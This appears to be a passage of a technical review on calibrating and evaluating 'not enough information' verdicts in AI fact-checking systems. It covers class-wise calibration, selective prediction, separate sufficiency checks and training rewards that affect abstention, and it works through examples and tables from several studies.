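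The measurement has several weak points. Two bands are too few to give a calibration error, and the lower one groups a value of 0.84 with far lower values. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. The meaning of the values is also unclear. He and colleagues call them logits, a model's raw scores before conversion to probabilities. Their main text has most values near 0, which would fit logarithms of probabilities, where 0 means certainty. Their appendix has most values near 1, which would fit ordinary probabilities, but it also reports a cluster between −20 and −10. On a logarithmic scale, −10 is a probability of about 0.00005. A model should almost never choose a label with so low a probability, so some of the low values may be errors in reading the output.

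The set-up alone could also have produced the reversal. These models could search at most three times, while the reference label depends on evidence annotators found. If the searches turn up nothing useful, NEI is the right verdict on the retrieved passages, and the model should be confident in it. The scoring still counts that verdict as wrong if the annotators' evidence settles the claim. Repeating the measurement with fixed packets of evidence would remove this problem.

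So the result is only a hint, but there are good reasons to expect NEI confidence to be unreliable.

### An absence has no passage to cite

One passage can be enough to support a claim, but NEI means that no passage in the packet, alone or combined with others, settles it. Suppose a verifier reads eight passages, none of them decisive, and assigns a 98% probability to each one being indecisive. If its errors are independent, it should assign a probability of only 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% to all eight being indecisive. With 20 passages, the figure drops to 67%. A well-calibrated verifier should therefore often be less confident in NEI when the packet is longer, even if the extra passages are useless.

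Language models also seem worse at noticing what is missing than what is present. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify what was missing from a document. They did consistently better when a marker such as "<missing line>" stood in each gap. The proposed explanation is that attention, the mechanism these models use to draw on earlier text, has nothing to draw on at an unmarked gap.

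*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models checked AI-written clinical notes for errors. A verification panel upheld 32.2% of the reported wrong doses and 24.6% of the reported fabrications, but only 6.1% of the reported omissions. Marking where the omissions are can't help, because anyone who could place the markers would already have found the omissions. When the researchers had a program search for a better prompt, the best one it found instructed the judge to list the items that should be there and look for each one. A verifier could likewise list the facts needed to verify a claim and check whether the evidence contains each one.

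### Doubt about the evidence and doubt about the standard

In the earlier case of the two men and the bacon, the packet plainly did not name the men. A verifier could be certain of that and still not know whether the right label was *supported* or NEI, because that depended on how strict the annotators were. The probability that the label is NEI is roughly

P(the packet has a gap) × P(annotators treat that gap as decisive)

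For the bacon claim this might be 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5, and for a long packet that the verifier may have misread, it might be 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5. Rereading the packet could resolve the doubt in the second case but not in the first, which requires a clearer rule about what counts as enough evidence.

The doubt about the standard is partly justified, since annotators also often disagree about whether evidence is sufficient, as they did in AmbiFC. He and colleagues give an example from their own data, in which the claim is that Honda Racing is an annual event and the evidence is that the Honda Winner is a motorcycle. They list its label as disputed between *refuted* and NEI. Under the silence rule it is clearly NEI, but a model trained on *refuted* would learn to give that label, and a model tested against it would be marked wrong for answering NEI.

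Some systems also use NEI for any kind of doubt. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a verifier that changes every verdict with confidence below 0.6 to NEI. *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) similarly changes low-confidence verdicts to "uncertain", its name for NEI. Under such a rule, a verifier that gives *supported* 0.48, *refuted* 0.42 and NEI 0.10 returns NEI, even though NEI scored lowest. A single confidence figure cannot describe both this verdict and one where the verifier found that evidence was missing.

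Models may mix the two meanings even without such a rule. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 label possible answers to medical questions as true, false or unknown and state their confidence in each label. The models gave lower confidence for "unknown" labels. Ranjan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models abstain when they are uncertain, which is reasonable for their purpose. But if "unknown" means that the evidence doesn't settle the answer, a model should sometimes be very confident in that label. The lower confidence suggests that the models' ratings partly reflected doubt about the medical answer.

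*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) defines confidence as the probability that evidence supports the claim. By that definition, a clearly refuted claim and a clearly unresolved one both get a score near 0, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them.

### What reasoning does to the final label's probability

Many verifiers now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. If a verifier concludes in its reasoning that the passages don't establish where the founder was born, it then gives the label NEI a probability close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

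Suppose a verifier reads the same packet ten times. Its reasoning leads to NEI six times and to *supported* four times, and each time it gives the final label a probability of 0.99. Averaged over the ten readings, the probability of NEI is about 0.60. The final label's probability is misleading in any one reading because it leaves out the uncertainty about which line of reasoning the model will follow.

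Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this explanation on models that answer questions about images. In 3,900 cases where the model's reasoning contained its answer, they masked every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recalculated the answer's probability. The table shows how well that probability ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is a random order and 1 is perfect.

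| What the model had before its answer | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.475 |
| Reasoning with random words masked | 0.210 |

Masking the answer restored nearly all of the lost ranking quality, while masking the same number of random words restored little. The loss came from the model committing to an answer before giving it. Length was not the cause, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence.

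There is similar evidence from models that judge text, though not from claim verification. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o score chatbot replies and measured how widely its probabilities spread over the possible scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. When the model chose between two replies, the spread fell from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 with it.

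He and colleagues suggest that their models' confidence values cluster at the high end partly because reasoning resolves uncertainty, but some of that uncertainty is probably hidden rather than resolved. This affects all three labels, so it does not explain why NEI did worse than the others, but it makes label probabilities less informative for every verdict.

### Rare NEI cases make NEI verdicts less reliable

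A verifier's NEI verdicts can also become less reliable without any change in the verifier. Suppose it recognises 80% of unresolved claims and wrongly answers NEI on 10% of settled ones. If a share π of all claims is unresolved, the share of its NEI verdicts that are right is

0.8π / (0.8π + 0.1(1 − π))

The table applies this to 1,000 claims.

| Share of claims that are unresolved | Correct NEI verdicts | Wrong NEI verdicts | NEI verdicts that are right |
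|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 267 | 67 | 80% |
| 9.2%, as in AVeriTeC's training set | 74 | 91 | 45% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |

Many test sets, including most of those He and colleagues used, have equal numbers of each label. A verifier that assigns 0.8 confidence to every NEI verdict would look perfectly calibrated on such a set if 80% of those verdicts were correct. If only 5% of the claims it checks in practice are unresolved, its confidence in those verdicts would be 50 percentage points too high.

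Overall accuracy does not reflect this problem. Measured as how often the verifier correctly judges whether the evidence settles a claim, it is 87% in the first row and about 90% in the last. It rises because definite verdicts, which make up most of the total, are more likely to be correct when unresolved claims are rarer.

If the developer knows the new share of unresolved claims, the correction is simple. A confidence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. When the share falls from one third to 5%, the odds that a claim is unresolved fall from 0.5 to 0.053. The verifier's odds should shrink by the same factor, from 4 to 0.42, which is a probability of 0.30, as in the table.

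The correction assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, but they may change. The small Qwen model in the last section recognised far fewer unresolved claims once it searched all of Wikipedia. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two rates from a separate sample that both people and the model have judged. When unresolved claims are rare, that sample has to be large. If 5% of claims are unresolved, a sample of 500 contains only 25 of them, and a model that recognises 20 of those 25 has a result compatible with a true recall from about 61% to 91%.

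### What a pooled figure hides

Suppose a verifier returns 100 verdicts, all with a confidence of 0.8.

| Verdicts | Number | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite | 80 | 72 | 90% | −0.10 |
| NEI | 20 | 8 | 40% | +0.40 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0 |

The calibration error over all verdicts is zero, but the NEI verdicts are right only half as often as their confidence implies. With a penalty of 3 for every wrong verdict, the confidence threshold for publishing is 0.75, so a system following Chow's rule would publish every verdict. The definite verdicts would earn 72 − 3 × 8 = 48 points, and the NEI verdicts would lose 28.

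*Class-wise calibration* requires confidence to match accuracy for each label separately. For a verifier that returns one verdict v with one confidence p, the condition is

P(the verdict is right | verdict = v, confidence = p) = p, for every v and p

Here the gaps are 0.10 and 0.40, or 0.16 when weighted by the number of verdicts. If a verifier gives a probability to every label, another version of the measure can check each label's probability on all cases, including those where the verifier chose a different label. For example, NEI should be the correct label for 20% of the cases where the verifier gave it a probability of 0.2. This version also detects when a verifier never answers NEI, as happened with the placeholder-trained one on hard cases. The simpler version misses this failure because there are no NEI verdicts to check.

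A correction based only on the confidence figure can't fix the verifier in the table, because 0.8 should become 0.9 for definite verdicts and 0.4 for NEI. The correction must also use the verdict. For models that judge text, *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) draws the same distinction between a single global correction and *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within many groups at once.

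Fact-checking papers often report only a calibration error pooled across labels. Dixit and Pandey report a very low error of 0.0125 for their best system on FEVER, but this figure covers all three labels, so there could still be a gap like the one above. The seven inputs to their confidence model include the length of the explanation and the agreement among sampled answers, but not the label.

A pooled figure can also make a cautious system look worse than it is. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested a GPT-5.4-based system on 95 claims, all either true or false, and the system answered "uncertain" on six. The calibration error counts each "uncertain" answer as wrong at its stated confidence, so higher confidence that the evidence falls short worsens the score. The Brier score treats each as a 50% chance that the claim is true, which adds 0.25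 per claim to the total before averaging. The six claims account for 41% of that total. Without them, the system's Brier score would be 0.024 instead of 0.0385, close to the 0.021 of the best system that always answered.

For a three-label verifier, a more useful report would give:

- the number, average confidence and accuracy of each kind of verdict
- recall and the false-alarm rate for NEI, with the share of NEI claims in the test set
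- the AUROC among NEI verdicts alone, to show whether confidence separates the right ones from the wrong ones
- the same figures for hard NEI cases, with intervals

The intervals matter because the groups are small. With 8 of 20 NEI verdicts right, the true accuracy could be from about 22% to 61%. This range is wide, but it excludes the stated 80%.

### Stated confidence, label probabilities and agreement

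Besides stated confidence and label probabilities, developers can use agreement, which means running the model several times and counting how often the verdicts match. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, compared stated confidence with label probabilities on claims that models judged from memory. They also tested a form of consistency that differs from counting votes. They had the model explain a claim once on the assumption that it was true and once on the assumption that it was false, and a second model scored how far the explanations contradicted each other. A model that knows Canberra is Australia's capital should say so either way. These are the calibration errors on HoVer claims that need four facts:

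| Model | Stated | Label probability | Consistent explanations | Last two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Across three datasets and five models, label probabilities had a lower error than stated confidence in 8 of 15 comparisons. Confidence measured by the consistency of a model's explanations had a lower error than stated confidence in 14. Wang and colleagues recommend the combined measure and describe it as the best in nearly all settings, but in their results consistency alone did better in 9 of the 15 comparisons and the combined measure in 5.

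These results do not show which confidence measure works for NEI, because Wang and colleagues removed the NEI claims from SciFact and HoVer's labels merge NEI with *refuted*. A measure may also have a lower calibration error only because it produces lower scores, which offsets the models' usual overconfidence.

Agreement among repeated answers can capture uncertainty that the answer's probability misses when a model reasons. In the image experiments, Welch and colleagues compared a standard Qwen model with a version trained to reason. On visual mathematics problems, the ranking score for the answer's probability was 0.432 in the standard model and 0.011 in the reasoning model, while the score for agreement among ten answers rose from 0.345 to 0.767. However, when the models had to name a pet's breed, a task where reasoning did not improve accuracy, the score for agreement fell from 0.525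 to 0.223.

Agreement between samples also fails as a measure of confidence when a model makes the same mistake every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three more samples. For 6 of the 17 wrong answers, all the extra samples repeated the mistake. But rewording the prompt without changing its meaning shifted stated confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, enough to change 4% to 9% of decisions at a threshold of 0.8.

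Which confidence measure ranks best also depends on how they are compared. On 50 hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement correlated best with being right, while stated confidence was better for choosing which questions to skip. With so few questions, neither difference was clear. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the better measure can change with the method of comparison even when the answers are the same.

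For NEI, it also matters how a developer turns the three label probabilities into one number. Warren and colleagues, in their experiment with 208 readers, used entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal:

u = −Σ P(label) × log P(label)

A verifier split evenly between *supported* and *refuted* has an entropy of 0.69, and so does one split evenly between *supported* and NEI. The first case requires help interpreting the evidence, while the second may require more evidence. Keeping all three probabilities preserves this difference, as does keeping the count for each label when the model answers repeatedly. If six of ten answers are NEI and four are *supported*, the disagreement is about whether the evidence is sufficient, and a reviewer knows to look for a gap in it.

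## Checking sufficiency in a separate step

A developer can leave the verdict model unchanged and add a second decision about whether to release each verdict. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes such a system as two functions. F(c, E) returns a verdict, and g(c, E) returns 1 to release it or 0 to withhold it. NEI is one of the verdicts F can return, while the system abstains when g is 0, so it can withhold an NEI verdict just as it can withhold a "supported" one.

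### Ranking verdicts by a score

In *selective prediction*, the system gives each verdict a score and releases only those whose scores reach a threshold. The score can be the model's confidence or anything else that tends to be higher when the verdict is right. Suppose ten verdicts have scores of 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45 and 0.30, and the fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth are wrong.

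| Threshold | Released | Wrong among them | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.70 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |

Plotting the error rate against coverage gives the error–coverage curve, which most papers call the risk–coverage curve. A score unrelated to correctness would give a roughly flat line at 40%. A common summary is the area under the curve, estimated here by averaging the error rate over all ten possible cut-offs. This average is 0.19, compared with about 0.40 for a random order and 0.11 for a perfect one.

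A threshold of 0.80 halves the error rate but withholds two correct verdicts. If the score is an accurate probability, Chow's rule gives the threshold. Otherwise, the developer has to choose it using labelled cases.

A poor score can even raise the error rate. Abdaljalil and colleagues split each claim into conditions and use a small language model to measure how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts each one. Their score is the largest gap between the two among the essential conditions:

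score = max |support − contradiction|

This formula works poorly for NEI verdicts. If a packet clearly shows that Mira founded Acme but not where she was born, the first condition alone gives the verdict a high score. If the packet is about football, NEI is right, but every gap is near 0, so the system withholds the verdict.

On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with the answers yes, no and maybe, withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of answers raised the error rate for all six language models tested. For the most accurate model, it rose from 44.0% to 46.3%. But Abdaljalil and colleagues report lower error when the system withholds more answers. They also tested on SciFact, but those scores are possible only if every claim in the sample had the same label, so they are weak evidence about a three-way task.

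### Letting the verdict model decide

In Yang's Evidence Chain Evaluation, an agent built on GPT-5.4 both gathers the evidence and judges it, with no separate scorer despite the system's name. The agent spends up to eight rounds gathering evidence with web search, two searches of research papers and a tool that runs code. It then gives its verdict (confirmed, refuted or uncertain), its confidence and a grade for its sources in a single reply. The highest grade is for direct checks by running code, and the lowest is for the model's own memory. No formula combines these outputs, and the system abstains whenever the model answers "uncertain".

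The agent answered 89 of the 95 test claims and got 87 of those right (97.8%). The same model with ordinary web search had to answer every claim and got 93 right (97.9%). Abstaining therefore left six claims unanswered without making the other answers more accurate. Plain search made only two errors, so the test left little room for improvement.

Five of the six withheld verdicts relied on web pages rather than papers or official documents. Yang takes this as a sign of caution about weak sources, but most of the other claims relied on web pages too, so the pattern is weak evidence of such caution.

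### Combining a sufficiency rating with confidence

Joren and colleagues did build a separate step, for question answering. It does not abstain every time a rater calls the passages insufficient, but uses the rating as one of two signals:

1. The answering model reads the question and passages, answers, and estimates its confidence. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers and asked the model five times whether an answer was right. For commercial models, they asked for the two likeliest answers and their probabilities.
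2. FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model trained to evaluate text, labels the passages sufficient (1) or insufficient (0). It reads them in chunks and calls the whole set sufficient if any chunk is.
3. A logistic regression turns both signals into a probability that the answer is wrong.
4. The system abstains when that probability is too high.

The third step has the form

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficient)))

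where the program learns a, b and c from labelled examples. If c is negative, an answer with a given confidence is more likely to pass when the passages are sufficient.

Joren and colleagues compared this with confidence alone at the same coverage. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles, accuracy rose by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage, and by more than 10 points for Gemma 27B when the system answered only its safest questions. On the harder MuSiQue dataset, Gemma answered only 18.4% of questions correctly and the learned value of c was 0, so the sufficiency rating added nothing.

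The second step can miss sufficient evidence when it is split across chunks. If one chunk names Acme's founder and another gives her birthplace, neither is sufficient alone, so FLAMe will call the set insufficient. FLAMe was right on 87.8% of the 115 difficult cases mentioned earlier, compared with 93% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which read the passages whole.

The researchers also fine-tuned the answering models themselves on examples where "I don't know" replaced some of the original answers. The tuned models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Mistral abstained more after some of this training but also gave fewer right answers. A separate step avoids that side effect because it doesn't alter the answers.

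A fact-checker would need to use the rating differently, because insufficient evidence is a reason to release an NEI verdict. A sensible scheme would be:

| Model's verdict | Packet rated sufficient | Packet rated insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Supported or refuted | Release it | Search again, or change it to NEI |
| NEI | Read the packet again | Release it |

### Adding evidence until there is enough

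Chen, Kong and Cai (2026), in *MiniVer-V*, applied a sufficiency check to claims about 195 short videos, mostly from Chinese social media. Of these claims, 97 are supported, 39 refuted and 59 NEI. The evidence consists of text descriptions of video frames, speech transcripts and web search results, divided into 5,510 units. Claude Sonnet 4 scores the evidence and makes the judgements, and a program handles the rest:

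1. The model scores each unit's relevance to the claim.
2. The program forms a pool of up to ten high-scoring units, with at least two from the video and three from the web.
3. The program adds units one at a time, most relevant first. After each addition, the model judges whether the evidence is sufficient for a definite verdict and states its confidence.
4. When the model answers "sufficient" with a confidence of at least 0.8, the program stops adding units and removes any that the model finds unnecessary.
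5. The model gives a verdict on the remaining units. If the pool runs out first, the program returns NEI without asking for a verdict.

One claim was that a Sydney entrepreneur had used ChatGPT and the protein-structure program AlphaFold to create a drug that halved his dog's tumour. The search stopped with four of the 74 available units, the same four that human annotators chose, and the model correctly answered *supported*.

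| | All evidence | Search with sufficiency check |
|---|---|---|
| Average units used | 27.7 | 4.5 |
| Right definite verdicts | 96 of 165 | 83 of 134 |
| Right NEI verdicts | 15 of 30 | 23 of 61 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.518 | 0.510 |

The search gave 31 fewer definite verdicts, which removed 18 wrong ones and 13 right ones. Accuracy on definite verdicts rose from 58% to 62%. With a penalty of λ for a wrong definite verdict and μ for a wrong NEI, the totals are

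- all evidence: 111 − 69λ − 15μ
- search: 106 − 51λ − 38μ

If wrong NEI verdicts carry no penalty, the search performs best for any λ above 0.28, but using all the evidence always performs best if both errors carry the same penalty.

The rule that returns NEI when the pool runs out matters most for recall. The same search recognised 12 of the 59 unresolved claims without the rule and 23 with it. But 22 of the 39 claims the rule applied to had a definite reference label, so it was right 44% of the time, on a test set where 30% of claims are NEI.

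One of these mistakes concerned a claim that an American company called "Newkins" was the first in the world to sell custom babies. The pool contained all five units that annotators considered enough to refute the claim, but the model never classified them as sufficient. When given all the evidence together, it identified that the real company had a different name, charged a different price and screened for far fewer traits. Checking units one by one may work better for claims that a single fact can settle than for claims that mix truth with exaggeration.

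The more common error was stopping too early, which led to definite verdicts on 36 unresolved claims. Repeated checking may be part of the cause, since one mistaken "sufficient" ends the search. If each check on an unresolved claim had a 5% chance of that mistake, and the errors were independent, ten checks would give a 40% chance of stopping wrongly. The real checks share most of their evidence, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, but every extra check still adds some risk. The developer could reduce this risk by requiring a second, independent reading before stopping.

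A much simpler method did about as well as the search. Chen and colleagues gave the model all the evidence and changed any definite verdict with a confidence below 0.8 to NEI. This gave a macro-F1 of 0.525, and the difference from the search was well within the noise. The main benefit of the search is therefore a short list of evidence that a person can inspect, although producing it takes many more model calls.

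With GPT-5.5 as the verifier, the search again scored almost as well as using all the evidence (0.559 against 0.586). With the open model Qwen2.5-72B, it scored clearly lower than using all the evidence (0.489 against 0.580). Qwen ended with just one unit of evidence on 60% of the videos, compared with 17% for Claude, so it seems to have judged the evidence sufficient too readily.

### Judging the packet as a whole

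Whether the evidence is sufficient depends on the whole packet, whereas relevance can be judged one passage at a time. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) takes this distinction from evidence law, where an exhibit is relevant if it bears on a fact that matters to the case, but the record as a whole is sufficient only if a reasonable person could reach the finding from it. None of the three passages about Acme's founder supports the claim alone, so a system that looks for the single most supportive passage may find nothing.

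Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, tried to judge the whole set in question answering. Their system receives a question, a proposed answer and the retrieved passages. A small encoder first gives each passage probabilities of supporting the answer, refuting it or being neutral. A program then summarises these across the set, including the strongest support, the strongest refutation, how much the passages disagree and how reliable the retrieval seems. A logistic regression uses the summary to choose among *supported*, *refuted* and *insufficient*. The release score is

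s = P(supported) − β × u

where u measures uncertainty and conflict, and β sets how much they count. If P(supported) is 0.80, u is 0.30 and β is 0.5, the score is 0.65, and a threshold of 0.70 would withhold the answer. The system releases only answers labelled *supported*, but a fact-checker would also want to release well-founded refutations.

The test set has 4,026 examples built from 900 HotpotQA questions by removing evidence or altering the answer. These are the error rates among released answers, for SURE-RAG and for two simpler ways of combining the same passage scores:

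| Method | 30% coverage | 50% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest passage | 31.8% | 40.5% | 53.4% |
| Average over passages | 25.9% | 37.8% | 53.5% |
| SURE-RAG | 16.4% | 36.0% | 54.6% |

The advantage disappears at 70% coverage, probably because of the test set. Only about a third of the proposed answers appear to have been supported, so more than half of the answers would be wrong for any system that released 70% of them, which makes the results at 30% coverage more informative.

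On the three-way labels, SURE-RAG's macro-F1 was 0.895, close to the 0.889 of an ordinary encoder that read all the passages at once. But SURE-RAG also used retrieval scores that came from how the researchers built the dataset, and without them its macro-F1 dropped to 0.837. Reading the passages together therefore judges the set at least as well as combining separate scores, though it is harder to see why such an encoder reached its verdict.

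SURE-RAG outperformed GPT-4o on its own test set, with these constructed gaps, but did worse on ordinary errors. On HaluBench, a set of answers labelled for whether their source text supports them, SURE-RAG's F1 for finding unsupported answers was 0.334, compared with 0.739 for GPT-4o. Qiu and colleagues attribute the reversal to HaluBench's longer answers, different labels and lack of controlled evidence conditions.

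### What happens to a withheld verdict

After withholding a verdict, a system can search for the missing evidence. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*, trained a small judge model to classify the evidence as sufficient or insufficient and, if it is insufficient, to output what is missing in a fixed format. For the question "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?", the first search may show that Chris Columbus directed the film but not where he was born. The judge can then list "Chris Columbus" as the target and "country of birth" as the missing attribute, and the program adds both to the next query. On HotpotQA, this system's answers exactly matched the reference for 43.3% of questions, compared with 32.7% for an earlier system that also judged when to stop searching.

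After four rounds, however, it answers even if the judge still finds a gap. A fact-checker should return NEI at that point and can show readers the gap the judge named. MiniVer-V's check also prompts the model to name what is missing, but its search adds the next most relevant unit regardless of the reply.

Searching again has helped less in fact-checking. Pavlíček and colleagues let their 9B model judge whether an evidence packet was sufficient and propose up to two further searches. When searching all of Wikipedia, the first search failed to retrieve all the reference evidence for 19 claims, and the extra searches completed it for only one. Across FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, the change in accuracy ranged from −2 to +3 points in one run and from +1 to +4 in another, while the procedure more than doubled the number of model calls.

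When a model's verdict contradicts its own assessment of the passages, as in the Labor Day case, a program could change the verdict to match the assessment instead of withholding the verdict. This would have given the right label in all five such cases with complete evidence, and in 19 of 27 similar cases across ten models.

Another option is a fallback, such as keeping the single judge's verdict when the Tribunal abstains. Pavlíček and colleagues found that this combination made every judge 3 to 10 points more accurate, but it also overturned four or five of every hundred correct verdicts.

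If a person reviews the claims a system withholds, the system and the person need a joint score. For example, if the system releases verdicts on 80 of 100 claims and gets 72 right, a fact-checker who can search further might get 19 of the other 20 right, for a total of 91. A fact-checker who sees only the same limited evidence as the system might get 12 right, for a total of 84. The withheld claims are usually the hard ones, so a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary claims doesn't predict this total well.

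### When the claims or the models change

A threshold usually transfers well to new cases of the same kind. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports that thresholds chosen on one half of a test set produced abstention rates on the other half that were within 1.2 percentage points of the intended rate on average. It is harder to transfer a threshold to a different mix of claims, for definite verdicts as well as for NEI. Suppose a system releases definite verdicts on 80% of settled claims, and 95% of those verdicts are right. It also releases definite verdicts on 20% of unresolved claims, and all of those are wrong.

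| Unresolved claims per 1,000 | Definite verdicts released | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 740 | 56 | 7.6% |
| 500 | 500 | 120 | 24% |

The threshold and the system's behaviour on each kind of claim are the same in both rows, but the error rate triples.

Stricter statistical guarantees do not remove the problem. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested several methods on two small Qwen models, using inputs that differed from the data used to set the thresholds. With a target error rate of 5%, methods that had to certify a threshold on the original data usually found none that qualified. They answered 0.0% of the new inputs with one model and 1.4% with the other. A method with a weaker guarantee answered 53.6% and 73.8%, but its error rates were 24.5% and 12.1%. A fact-checking service would therefore need to label a sample of its new claims and reset the threshold.

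A check that worked with one verdict model can also stop working with another. Across ten models, the validation rules used by Pavlíček and colleagues changed 114 verdicts to NEI. Of these, 57 had been correct before the change, and 22 became correct because of it. The net effect per model ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of fifteen, depending on how reliably the model filled in the fields that the rules checked.

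A second model helps only if it catches errors that the first one makes. If the verdict model is wrong on 10 of 100 claims, a rater that misses 10% of those errors lets one through, while a rater that tends to misread the same passages and misses 60% lets six through. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a comparison of 71 models in which, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. In their own Tribunal, using a larger auditor or one from another model family did not make the verdicts more accurate or more independent of the single judge.

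A sufficiency check also has to beat simpler ways of abstaining, and the fair comparison is with a plain confidence threshold at the same coverage. *SAFE-MR* (2026), a proposal for detecting rumours in posts with images, points out that beating a model forced to answer everything does not show that learning about sufficiency helped. Joren and colleagues found a gain over a confidence threshold at matched coverage in most of their tests. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference, though they did not match coverage.

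## Training with a fixed penalty for wrong answers

A separate sufficiency check doesn't change how readily the verdict model itself answers. Reinforcement learning can change this, and the usual rewards make models more likely to answer when they shouldn't. Nearly all the experiments on this use question answering, where a model either answers or says "I don't know", so they are only indirect evidence about NEI verdicts.

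### What happens without a penalty

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models decline questions that they should not answer outright. It draws more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out a detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it at a stated dose per kilogram. A response counts as an abstention if it expresses doubt or points out the problem. A small Llama model classifies the responses, with 88% accuracy on a hand-labelled sample.

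The 24% drop in abstention that Ravikumar cites comes from comparing two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. It is little direct evidence about rewards, because developers trained both reasoning models to imitate written reasoning. The Tülu 3 models are better evidence, since their developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved in the first two stages, where the model imitates good replies and then learns which replies people prefer. It got worse in the third stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage.

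Longer reasoning did not increase abstention either. When one of the reasoning models was allowed 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of maths problems and fell on another. The reasoning often included statements of doubt but still ended in a definite answer.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the effect of a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They trained four small models with it on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt told the model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. OpenAI's o3-mini created the unanswerable problems by rewriting solvable ones, for example by deleting a condition. In one problem, the solver must find the number erased from a list of consecutive integers, given the average of the rest. Without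 the condition that the list starts at 1, the problem has no unique answer, but a trained model assumed a list of 18 integers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which "I don't know" earned the full point. The table shows how often each model declined unanswerable questions.

| Test questions and training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
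|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, ordinary training | 1% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Maths, 10% unanswerable | 81% | 85% | 4% | 79% |
| Factual, ordinary training | 1% | 9% | 16% | 1% |
| Factual, 10% unanswerable | 94% | 99% | 35% | 70% |

Accuracy on solvable maths problems usually fell by five points or less. So three of the four models learned to decline even though wrong answers carried no penalty, because "I don't know" was sometimes the right answer. The factual results are less convincing because all the factual test questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined every one would have scored 100%. The training labels were also imperfect, since about 13% of the 300 rewritten problems checked by hand were not valid unanswerable problems.

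More recent models show a similar weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with chat versions of the same models. The test used questions from AbstentionBench and school maths problems with one quantity removed, and the prompt warned that information might be missing. The chat versions did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while the reasoning versions did the opposite. Some of that reversal may be because the reasoning versions are better at the answerable questions, not because they are worse at abstaining.

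The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but continued reasoning afterwards. A year earlier, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reported that reasoning models internally recognise unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore added a penalty for reasoning beyond the point where the model has determined whether information is missing. This raised abstention performance by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

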